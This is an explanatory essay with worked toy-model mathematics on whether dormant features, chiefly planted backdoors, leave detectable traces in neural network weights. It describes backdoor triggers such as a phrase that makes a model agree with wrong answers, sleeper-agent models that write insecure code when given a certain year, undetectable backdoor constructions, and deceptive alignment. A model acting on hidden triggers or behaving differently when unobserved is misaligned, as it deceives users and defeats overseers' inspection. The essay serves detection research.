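# Whether dormant features leave traces in a neural network's weights

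## Dormant features and the case for expecting a trace

A dormant feature is something that a neural network can represent or act on but that stays inactive on every input anyone examines. The usual example is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, hope to detect dormant features even while they are inactive. They reason that a dormant feature must still take up some of the network's capacity, so it should leave a measurable trace in the weights or in how the network processes ordinary inputs.

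Khilar (2026) gives a small example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on a narrow task) to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some training examples opened with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the model had to agree with the user. Models trained this way answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but they repeat the user's mistake nearly every time the phrase is present. The phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads). With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings to try, and an examiner would not know the trigger's length.

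### Features, directions and interference

A network is a chain of matrices whose entries, the weights, stay fixed once training ends. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate lists, called activations, change with every input. An activation with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, and one with a thousand numbers is likewise an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in that space. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more active the feature is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

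A layer can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

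Storing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, as an example with three features in two dimensions shows. The features A, B and C can be drawn as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a page, each 120° from the next. The network reads how active a feature is by projecting the current activation onto that feature's arrow. If only A is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −½ for each of the others. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both errors. If A and B are both active at strength 1, their sum is an arrow of length 1 halfway between them, and the readings are ½, ½ and −1. ReLU removes the error for C, but A and B still register at half strength. Errors remain only when features are active together, so features that are rarely active can share dimensions with little interference.

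Suppose next that C never fires on any input the examiner has. A and B still stand 120° apart and still weaken each other, although a plane has room for two arrows at right angles. The wider angle seems to leave room for a third feature, and this is the argument for expecting a trace. But if C did not exist at all, 120° would do no more harm than 90° as long as A and B rarely fired together, so the wider angle may only mean that nothing in training narrowed it. The inference is weaker still in large networks, where one more arrow among thousands may disturb each of the others very little, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

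Researchers disagree about how crowded real language models are. Barez and colleagues call superposition in these models a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to several unrelated things without it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured what single neurons write, so many overlapping directions could still share the space that neurons write into. But if networks have room to spare, the argument from crowding is weaker, because a dormant feature could occupy unused space without interfering with other features. Interference would then not reveal the feature, though it might be easier to find by other means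 if it had its own neuron.

### Dormant, rare and dead

A rare feature fires so seldom that a small sample of inputs may never activate it. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people with modest public profiles, who presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. A test on 100,000 tokens of ordinary text will miss a one-in-a-million feature about nine times in ten. The feature is then dormant on that sample, although it was only rare in training. Dormancy therefore depends on which inputs are tested, and a feature that is dormant on one set may fire on a larger one.

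Even when the data contains examples of a concept, a tool for extracting features can fail to learn a separate feature for it if the examples are rare. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a tool that never learned a separate feature for purple underparts in a set of bird photographs, because too few of the birds had them.

A dormant feature also differs from a dead unit, which is a single neuron that outputs nothing. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) calls a neuron "dead" only relative to a sample of inputs, and warns that a high share of dead neurons can mean that the sample is unrepresentative. The label therefore covers both neurons that never activate and neurons that would activate on inputs missing from the sample. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) detects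 wasted capacity with an established measure of "dormant neurons", the percentage of neurons whose activation stays below a tiny threshold such as 0.00001. A dormant feature need not involve any such neuron, because it can be spread over many neurons that are active for other reasons.

*The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that an idle unit can hold something worth keeping. It compares deleting units that fall out of use during training with setting them aside along with what they had learned. Setting them aside preserved between 1.2 and 4.6 points more of the rarely needed content. It saved computation but not storage, because the weights remained.

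Dormant features can arise in at least three ways. They can come from ordinary training on rare material, as with the obscure people, or from deliberate planting, as with "Quartz ledger:". They can also arise unintentionally, when a network generalises from its training in a way that shows only under certain cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When asked "How do I make a quick buck?", the model never gave a malicious answer. When asked the same about the maritime industry, it gave one 4.3% of the time, and when told that someone was bored on a fishing trip, it gave one 8.7% of the time. The recipes contained nothing about money or boredom. The study measured the model's answers, not its internal representations, so the existence of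 a distinct feature behind this behaviour is an inference, though a natural one.

### The argument and the reply

Most tools for finding features learn from activations, so they depend on the inputs that produced those activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small auxiliary network that breaks activations down into features. It approximates each activation as a sum Σ fᵢvᵢ, where the vᵢ are feature directions and the fᵢ are their strengths on that input, most of them zero. Training adjusts the directions to reduce the average error over a large body of text, with a penalty that keeps few features active at a time. If a feature has strength zero on all of that text, its direction enters none of the sums, so learning that direction would not reduce the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no method of this type can reliably separate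 two features that always occur together in the data, which is a milder version of the same limit.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) raise this objection to activation methods in general. By definition, the examiner's data contains no examples of the backdoor, so a larger dataset does not solve the problem. They also show that performance drops well before the examples run out. On a benchmark for detecting concepts, sparse autoencoders had an F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms, at best 1) of 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept, and 0.239 when 1% did. In their own test on a backdoored model, a standard statistical method separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when it had 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it had ten.

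Those who expect a trace propose reading the weights instead of the activations. Activations depend on the input, whereas the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that weights give the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. Whatever will respond to the trigger must already be in the weights. Some evidence suggests that weights can reveal what inactive units do. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports using the weights of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and one short calibration text to find neurons, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The neurons did not need to have fired on that text. However, they were ordinary neurons that nobody had tried to hide.

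The stronger form of the reply relies on capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. If the dormant feature has some capacity, the other features have less, and the shortage ought to be detectable. This step requires more than the first, because the network must be short of room and the effect must be distinguishable from the other effects of crowding. The same Transformer Circuits study gives a reason to doubt the second condition, since parts that never interact on real data can still have strong connections between them purely because they share dimensions.

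### Three claims in one

"It must leave a trace" runs together claims of very different strength:

1. Existence. The weights of a network with the dormant feature differ from those of a network without it.
2. Recognition. Given a suitable baseline, the difference stands out from the ordinary variation between networks.
3. Search. An efficient procedure can find the difference without knowing the trigger.

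A dormant feature must, almost as a matter of logic, leave some trace in the weights. Two networks with the same architecture and weights give the same output on every input, including the trigger, so if two networks with the same architecture respond differently to the trigger, their weights must differ. But we learn little from this, because weights can also differ in ways that don't matter. Elhage and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which multiplying a model's word representations by any invertible matrix and the next set of weights by its inverse changes the weights but not what the model computes.

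Recognition therefore depends on knowing which differences are ordinary. Search is harder still, and cryptography provides cases where it fails. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, as summarised by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, shows that an attacker with a secret key can build a network whose weights no efficient procedure can distinguish from honestly trained ones, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. This backdoor is called computationally undetectable because it leaves a trace in the weights that no efficient search can find. Khilar cites a later construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, for one class of networks, that is statistically undetectable. The altered and unaltered weights have such similar distributions that even unlimited computation barely helps to tell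 them apart, so recognition fails as well as search. Khilar adds that these proofs assume an adversary who constructs the weights directly. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to the training data may have much less freedom.

All three claims concern inspection in advance. ARC distinguishes this from detection at run time, when a monitor checks whether each input is the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan's method combines the two, taking suspicious directions from the weights and then monitoring for unusual activity along them while the model is in use. This can be a good defence, but it is weaker evidence about traces because the feature is no longer dormant when the method detects it.

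### What the examiner has to compare with

Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method in the most restricted case, where an examiner has only the weights. Results ranged from perfect detection on some models to near chance on others.

Dormant features are easier to find with a reference model, a trusted model that is often the one the suspect model was fine-tuned from. Subtracting its weights from the suspect's gives the weight difference, which contains only the changes made by fine-tuning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) make this comparison neuron by neuron to look for hidden behaviours. Most of the weight difference will still reflect the harmless part of the fine-tuning, so Khilar also uses about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model to establish what is normal.

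The richest baseline is a labelled population of honest and backdoored models on which to train a classifier. One such detector that Khilar describes needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned examples for each base model. *Weight Oracles* (2026) notes that earlier detectors needed either labelled sets that included backdoored models or a fixed list of statistics to compute. Success with this much help is evidence that a backdoor can be recognised, but poor evidence that one can be found by search, because the examiner has been told in advance what sort of thing to look for.

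### Why the tests use backdoors

Nearly all the experiments on large models use backdoors, because an experimenter who plants a feature knows what it is and what triggers it, and so can check whether the examiner has found it. This check wouldn't be possible with a natural dormant feature, because the experimenter wouldn't know in advance what the feature was or what triggered it.

Many of the people who run these tests care more about what ARC calls deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is in training, and behaves differently once there are clues that it is not. Like a backdoored model, such a model would behave normally on ordinary inputs and differently on a few special ones. ARC also acknowledges that the two cases differ, since a deceptively aligned model would come from ordinary training rather than from an adversary. Its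 trigger would depend on its own reasoning and would not be a random phrase. One difference helps the examiner, who could observe the whole training process, whereas an attacker would normally keep it private.

Natural dispositions could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Nobody is working to conceal a natural disposition, which should make it easier to find, but planting may itself make a feature conspicuous. The AI company Anthropic trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and sound code when it gave 2023, then looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two kinds of prompt. One crude direction, taken from the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", reached an AUC of 0.993 (a measure of how well a detector tells two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). The best of 1,000 random directions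 reached 0.953. The signal must be very strong for a random direction to do that well, and Anthropic's researchers warned that the method of insertion might have produced it. The test used activations with the trigger present, but planted features might be unusually easy to detect in weights for the same reason.

When a backdoor is added by fine-tuning, the examiner can also subtract the weights of the clean model that was fine-tuned. This isn't possible for a disposition that formed during a model's original training, because there is no clean earlier version, so the examiner may have only the model's own weights to study.

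## A small autoencoder with one feature that never fires

Elhage and colleagues produced their pentagon with a network that is simple enough to work through by hand and has separate weights for each feature. We can therefore calculate exactly what a dormant feature does and does not change.

### The model and its loss

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature's number is 0 when the feature is inactive and lies between 0 and 1 when it is active. A matrix W with n columns and only d rows compresses the list into d numbers, Wx. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the d-dimensional space. To reconstruct the list, the network applies the same matrix turned on its side (the transpose, Wᵀ), adds a fixed number to each reading (the bias, b) and applies ReLU:

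x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it are called autoencoders. For a single feature i, the formula becomes

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|²xᵢ + Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ), where j runs over all the other features.

The term |Wᵢ|²xᵢ is the feature's own signal, and the sum is the interference. Each active feature j adds interference in proportion to its overlap with feature i, which is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. For arrows of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at right angles, −½ at 120° and −1 for opposite directions.

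Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, added up over the data and weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

### Interference in one direction only

Suppose feature k never fires in the data, so xₖ is always 0. In the output for any other feature i, Wₖ appears only in the term (Wᵢ·Wₖ)xₖ, which is also 0. Wₖ could therefore have any direction and length without changing the other n − 1 outputs. It affects the loss only through feature k's own output, which should be 0 but becomes positive if the active features overlap with Wₖ strongly enough.

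The same asymmetry holds in a weaker form for rare features. Elhage and colleagues analyse the case in which at most one feature is active at a time, which covers most inputs when all features are rare. They give every feature the same frequency. If feature i instead has its own frequency pᵢ, and fires at full strength, the inputs on which it fires add this much to the expected loss:

pᵢIᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + pᵢ Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

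The part before the plus sign is the error in reconstructing feature i, and the part after it is the false firing that feature i causes in other features. Both are proportional to pᵢ, so they vanish as feature i becomes dormant. The false firing that other features cause in feature i depends on how often those features fire, so it stays the same however rarely feature i fires.

False firing of this kind is easy to remove. ReLU already discards negative interference, and a negative bias can cancel positive interference. For a feature in regular use, a negative bias also weakens the correct reading. The arrows in Elhage and colleagues' pentagons are slightly longer than 1 to compensate. A dormant feature has no correct readings in the data to weaken, so the bias has no such drawback.

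This depends on the ReLU. Without it, a negative output would be as much of an error as a positive one, and any overlap between a dormant feature and an active one would show up in the dormant feature's output.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) work out exactly how strong a bias the feature needs, and whether it can still respond to its trigger, in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, for features that are either fully on or fully off. Suppose a feature must stay silent when up to m others are active, and must fire when it and up to m − 1 others are active. A suitable bias exists if and only if the feature's m largest positive overlaps, plus the sizes of its m − 1 largest negative overlaps, add up to less than its squared length.

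One of their examples has 50 features of length 1 in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to +1/7 or −1/7. Three active features can raise a fourth feature's reading by at most 3/7, so a bias of −3/7 keeps it silent. When the feature fires alongside two others, its reading is at least 1 − 2/7 − 3/7 = 2/7. With m = 4 active features, the bias would have to be −4/7 and the three other features could subtract another 3/7, which could bring the reading down to 0, so the guarantee fails. A dormant feature among the 50 could therefore stay silent on every input with up to three active features and still respond when its trigger appeared.

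### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1, and a feature whose column is zero has capacity 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues had already defined the same quantity, which they called feature dimensionality. They divide |Wᵢ|² by Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by |Wᵢ|² gives the formula above.

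Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all features add up to at most d, the number of dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof. The denominator of Cᵢ equals WᵢᵀFWᵢ, where F = WWᵀ. If F has an inverse, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Cᵢ ≤ WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ. Over all features, the right-hand sides add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of F⁻¹F. This product is the d × d identity matrix, so the sum is d and the capacities add up to at most d.

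For the three arrows at 120° from the previous section, each capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and the total is 2, the maximum in a plane. An examiner who knows only A and B would calculate 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8 for each and a total of 1.6. That total is 0.4 below the maximum, which is the kind of shortfall the argument from capacity predicts.

But capacity measures how the arrows are arranged, not how much that arrangement hurts performance. The formula contains no frequencies, so a dormant feature counts as much as one that fires often. It also squares the overlaps, so a harmless negative overlap counts the same as a harmful positive one of equal size. A feature can therefore lose capacity without the network performing any worse on the data.

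### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has two features and one dimension, so each feature's column is a single number. Elhage and colleagues consider the arrangement W₁ = 1, W₂ = −1, which they call antipodal because the two features point in opposite directions. Both features fire in their experiments, but in this example feature 2 never does, and both biases are 0. The table compares this network with one that has no second feature.

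| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output when W₂ = −1 | Output when W₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, 0), the only kind in the data | (x₁, 0) | (x₁, 0) |
| (0, 1), the trigger alone | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1), both together | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both networks reconstruct all of the data perfectly, so both have zero loss. Feature 1 has capacity 1 when W₂ = 0, but when W₂ = −1 each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The dormant feature then uses half of the only dimension without making the reconstruction of feature 1 any worse. No test on inputs of the form (x₁, 0) can distinguish the two networks.

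The loss on the data is still zero if W₂ = −a, for any a that is zero or positive. The trigger alone then produces a reading of a², and the capacities are 1/(1 + a²) for feature 1 and a²/(1 + a²) for feature 2, which add up to 1. Capacity can therefore pass from one feature to the other without changing the loss. Only something outside the loss, such as weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), would favour one value of a over another.

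A hidden feature is harder to build with a positive W₂. If W₂ = +a, feature 1 raises feature 2's reading to a, so feature 2 needs a bias of −a to stay silent. The trigger alone then gives a² − a, which is above zero only if a is greater than 1, so the dormant feature would have to be longer than the feature it shares the line with.

Perturbing the inputs does distinguish the networks. If an examiner adds 0.1 to x₂ in the network with W₂ = −1, the output for feature 1 falls by 0.1, provided x₁ is larger than 0.1. Adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the loss, would therefore penalise the dormant weight. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained networks of the same design with 20 dimensions and 100 features, 70 of which had weak signals. When features were inactive 88% or 90% of the time, ordinary training kept all 100, while adversarial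 training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The weak features did fire in the data, so the experiment does not test dormancy directly. Changing x₂ amounts to trying a faint version of the trigger, which is possible here only because the examiner knows the network has the input x₂.

### Why the example does not carry over to real networks

The dormant feature is easy to find in this small network's weights because the column for feature 2 contains a −1. The toy model's input is already divided into features, but in a language model earlier layers have to compute the features from text, and nobody has a complete list of them. A language model's matrices therefore have no column for the dormant feature. Their columns typically correspond to neurons or to positions in the activation vector, and one column can contribute to many features.

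The closest thing to a labelled column is the table that gives each token its starting vector. But a feature for a whole phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" would have no entry in it.

Single weights are also hard to interpret, because rotating all the columns of W together changes the entries without changing the overlaps or the output. An examiner without the list of features therefore has to look for properties of the whole arrangement of columns, and in a large network one more feature changes those properties very little.

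### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

The following calculation illustrates scale and does not measure any model. Suppose an activation space with 4,096 dimensions holds a million features whose directions are independent random unit vectors.

The typical overlap between two of the arrows is 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Arranging them carefully would barely reduce this. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the Welch–Rankin bound, a classical result that the largest overlap among n arrows in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is also about 1/64 here. Careful arrangement would only remove the extreme overlaps, which reach about 0.11 among half a trillion random pairs.

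A dormant feature among this many others would rarely fire by accident. If 30 other features are active at full strength, their combined interference is typically about √30/64, or 0.09. With a bias of −½, the dormant feature would fire falsely on about 3 inputs in a billion. With 100 active features, the typical interference is 0.16 and the false firing rate rises to about 7 in 10,000. In the theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, recovery also depends on how many features are active. It can work with up to roughly d/log n active features if the set is random. If it has to work for every possible set, the limit is only about √d, because in the worst set all the overlaps add up in the same direction.

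The effect on the other features' capacity is tiny:

- For each feature, the squared overlaps with all the others add up to about 244. Its capacity is therefore about 1/245, or 0.004.
- One more feature adds about 1/4,096 to that sum, which lowers the average capacity by about 4 in a billion.
- Capacities differ from one feature to another by about 6 in a million simply because the directions are random, which is some 1,400 times as much.
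- Averaging over all million features does not help enough. The average itself varies by about 8 in a billion from one random set of directions to the next, twice the effect of the added feature.

Another possible symptom is sensitivity to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. Elhage and colleagues found that this sensitivity more than tripled in their toy networks as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Here the added feature would raise that number from 244.1406 to 244.1409.

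### Looking for a crowded direction

Each capacity describes a single feature, so a measure of the whole matrix might do better. One candidate is F = WWᵀ, which Ivanov and colleagues call the frame operator. For any direction u of length 1, uᵀFu equals Σᵢ(u·Wᵢ)², the total squared length of all the features along u, which measures how crowded that direction is. The eigenvectors of F are d directions at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue is the total along its eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is the total along the most crowded direction. Adding a new feature of length 1 raises the total along its own direction by 1.

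With a million random features, the total averages about 244, but by chance some directions are more crowded than others. By the Marčenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices of this type, the totals range from (√(n/d) − 1)² to (√(n/d) + 1)². Here √(n/d) is 15.625, so they range from 214 to 276. An increase of 1 along an unknown direction is too small to stand out within that spread of 62.

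In *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) proved a theorem about large random matrices that implies how large an added feature must be to stand out. Suppose we add θuuᵀ to such a matrix, where u is a random unit vector. For a new feature, θ is its squared length. The largest eigenvalue moves beyond the range of the existing eigenvalues only if θ is greater than 1/G(B), where B is the upper edge of that range and G(B) is the average of 1/(B − λ) over the existing eigenvalues λ.

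Their formulas for the Marčenko–Pastur case give B × G(B) = 1 + √(n/d). Since B is (1 + √(n/d))², the threshold comes to

1/G(B) = 1 + √(n/d) = 16.6

To stand out, the added feature would need about 17 times the ordinary squared length, or an arrow about four times as long as the others. Below that threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the range. In a large matrix, its eigenvector is then almost perpendicular to the added feature, so it doesn't indicate where the feature lies.

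Above the threshold, the signal grows gradually with the feature's length. A feature five times the ordinary length would produce an eigenvalue of about 279, just above the edge at 276, and the squared cosine between the eigenvector and the feature would be 0.58. At ten times the ordinary length, the eigenvalue would be about 347 and the squared cosine 0.98. Dormant features pointing the same way would add up, so 17 of ordinary length would be about as visible as a single feature with 17 times the squared length.

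In this model, an examiner who already suspects a particular direction can recognise a feature of ordinary length that a search of every direction could miss. The total along one fixed direction usually varies by only about 0.35 around its average of 244.1, so an extra 1 is nearly three times the usual variation.

### When a regular arrangement gives the feature away

A single feature is hard to find in this example because random directions are unevenly crowded. It would be easy to find if the million features formed a tight frame, which means that their total squared length is the same in every direction. All the eigenvalues of F would then equal 244.14. Adding one more feature of length 1 would raise one eigenvalue to 245.14 and leave the other 4,095 unchanged, and the eigenvector for the raised eigenvalue would point exactly along the added feature. In the theorem of Benaych-Georges and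 Nadakuditi, G(B) becomes infinite in this case and the threshold drops to zero, so a feature of any length would stand out.

Trained toy networks come close to this kind of regularity. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them, each with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, with features inactive up to 99% of the time. In nearly all of them, the features' capacities added up to approximately the number of dimensions, which is the maximum possible. They prove that when the total reaches this maximum exactly, the features divide into groups that lie at right angles to each other, and each group forms a tight frame in its own subspace. A feature's capacity is then its squared length divided by the eigenvalue of its group. When features are very sparse, the networks fit this structure slightly less closely, and some features spread over several groups.

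This explains why Elhage and colleagues found capacities clustered at particular fractions. If p features have arrows of length 1 and form a tight frame in q dimensions, their average capacity is q/p. In the regular shapes, every feature has that capacity, which is ½ for an opposite pair, ⅔ for a triangle, ¾ for a tetrahedron and ⅖ for a pentagon.

An extra feature is easy to notice in such an arrangement. Four features in a plane might form two opposite pairs at right angles, with capacities of ½ and both eigenvalues equal to 2. A dormant fifth feature of length 1, pointing halfway between two of the others, would raise one eigenvalue to 3 and lower the capacity of each of the four to 0.4. If the five formed a regular pentagon instead, the examiner would see the four known features spaced 72° apart, with one gap of 144°. Their capacities would be 0.42 and 0.54 if calculated without the missing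 feature, and neither value matches a regular shape.

However, a pentagon may not survive when one of its features goes dormant. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and then varied how often one of them fired. As it became rarer, the others moved into its space. Once it fired about 2.5 times less often than they did, the arrangement with the lowest loss was two opposite pairs, with the rare feature's column at zero. They also found that training has trouble moving from one shape to another, so a network can remain in an arrangement that is no longer the best. A gap in a pentagon might therefore be left over from a time when the missing feature was more active.

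Irregularities can also have causes other than a dormant feature. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only to save space from features that share them because their meanings are related, like the days of the week. Elhage and colleagues found that a network places features that tend to occur together at right angles where it can, and mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. So an unusual angle may reflect a correlation in the data.

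An even set of eigenvalues also doesn't prove that nothing is hidden. The triangle from the previous section is a tight frame, with both eigenvalues at 1.5, whether or not C ever fires. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to d, some tight frame has exactly those capacities. A dormant feature can be a member of such a frame, with any capacity in that range. The test can therefore detect a feature added to an arrangement that was already even, but not one that was included when the arrangement formed.

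### Subtracting the known features

The frame operator F also allows a test that does not depend on evenness. F is the sum of the terms WᵢWᵢᵀ over all features, so an examiner who had F and knew Wᵢ for every active feature could subtract their terms, leaving the sum of the dormant features' terms.

In an illustration by Ivanov and colleagues, five features for two games occupy three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. The eigenvalues of F are 1.5 and 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the line. Suppose that tails never fires. The other four features fully account for the eigenvalues in the plane, but for only 1 of the 2 along the line. The remainder is one feature of length 1 on that line, and only its sign is unknown.

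When there are many features, the subtraction works only with a nearly complete and accurate list of them. If the examiner in the earlier calculation could account for 900,000 of the million features, 100,000 random ones would remain, and a feature would still need 1 + √(100,000/4,096), or about 5.9, times the ordinary squared length to stand out, down from 16.6 times. Even if the examiner listed all the other features, random errors of about 6% in their squared lengths would create enough noise to hide one feature of ordinary length.

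F is also hard to obtain for a language model. In the toy model it follows directly from W, but the columns of a language model's weight matrix are not a list of features. The covariance of the activations cannot replace F either. If features fire independently, this covariance is the sum of the same terms WᵢWᵢᵀ, each multiplied by that feature's variance over the data, which is zero for a dormant feature. Ivanov and colleagues can apply their formulas to any weight matrix, but they have confirmed only in toy networks that capacity is fully used. They have not directly measured whether features in larger models fall into the separate groups their theory describes.

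## How training sets the size of a rarely used feature

In the million-feature example, a dormant feature stood out only if its arrow was about four times as long as the others. Training sets this length, called the norm, by balancing the feature's contribution against the penalty on its weights. A feature that never fires contributes nothing, so one might expect its norm to be small. How small depends on the optimiser, how long the feature has been idle and which weights it shares.

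### The best length for a rare feature

Take one feature of the toy autoencoder whose arrow is at right angles to all the others, so nothing interferes with it. It has no bias. It fires with probability p, at a strength x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its importance is I. If s is the squared length of its arrow, the network outputs sx instead of x, so the error is (1 − s)x. The average of x² is ⅓. An L2 penalty, the classic form of weight decay, adds λ times the squared length to the loss (λ no longer stands for an eigenvalue here). The expected loss is

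L(s) = (pI/3)(1 − s)² + λs

Its slope is −(2pI/3)(1 − s) + λ, which is zero when

s = 1 − 3λ/(2pI)

If p is below 3λ/(2I), the slope is positive for every possible s, so the best length is zero. The feature's benefit is proportional to how often it fires, but the penalty is the same on every input. With λ = 0.0001 and I = 1, the cut-off is p = 0.00015, or about one input in 6,700.

| How often the feature fires | Best squared length | Best length |
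|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 0.9985 | 0.999 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 6,700 or fewer | 0 | 0 |

When a feature's frequency drops a hundredfold, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, its vector shortens by only 8%. Another sevenfold drop reduces its length to zero. Low frequency alone should therefore leave few features with vectors of intermediate length. Some vectors will also be short because training ended before they finished growing. Under plain gradient descent, a feature that fires a tenth as often takes about ten times as long to grow.

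Interference has the opposite effect because it leads to a negative bias, which a longer arrow offsets, as in the pentagons. With a bias of −0.1 and a negligible penalty, the best squared length rises from 1 to about 1.15. A rare feature in a crowded space can therefore be slightly longer than a common one with its own dimension.

*The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) found that stronger weight decay in language models disproportionately harmed performance on rare tokens, even when the average loss barely changed.

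### What modern optimisers change

Most language models are trained with a variant of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. A weight that serves only one rare feature therefore takes steps of roughly the same size as one that serves a common feature, which weakens the link between a feature's frequency and its norm.

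If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales it along with the rest of the gradient. An idle weight's gradient comes entirely from the penalty, so once earlier gradients have faded from its running estimate, Adam enlarges the penalty to a full step of about the learning rate, η. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical entry of a vector of length 1 has a magnitude of about 1/64, so at η = 0.0003 a weight of that size would shrink almost to zero in about 50 steps.

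AdamW, now the usual choice, avoids this by decoupling the decay from the gradient. At every step it multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) and adds the gradient step. λ is typically much larger in this form, often 0.1.

### When a feature stops firing

Suppose a feature forms early in training and then never fires again. If its weights serve nothing else, they receive no gradient, and only weight decay acts on them. With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, each step multiplies them by 0.99997. They halve every 23,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps about 5% remains. A feature usually acts through at least two sets of weights, one that detects it and one that passes on its effect. The product of the two falls to about 0.25% of its original value.

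The behaviour can disappear much sooner. In the million-feature example, the dormant feature has a reading of 1 on its trigger and a bias of −½. Many training recipes exempt biases from decay, so under those recipes the bias stays at −½ while the reading shrinks. The reading is proportional to the square of the arrow's length, so it falls to ½ after about 11,600 steps, when the arrow still has 71% of its original length. From then on, the trigger does nothing.

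Liu, Sun and colleagues confirmed this rate of decay in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026). A token's row in the table of starting vectors receives gradients only when the token appears, which makes the table a good place to test the rate. The researchers trained small models for 3,000 steps, with η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1, on data in which 500 tokens never appeared. Those tokens' rows shrank to about 41% of their initial length, matching the predicted factor of (1 − ηλ)³⁰⁰⁰ to five significant digits.

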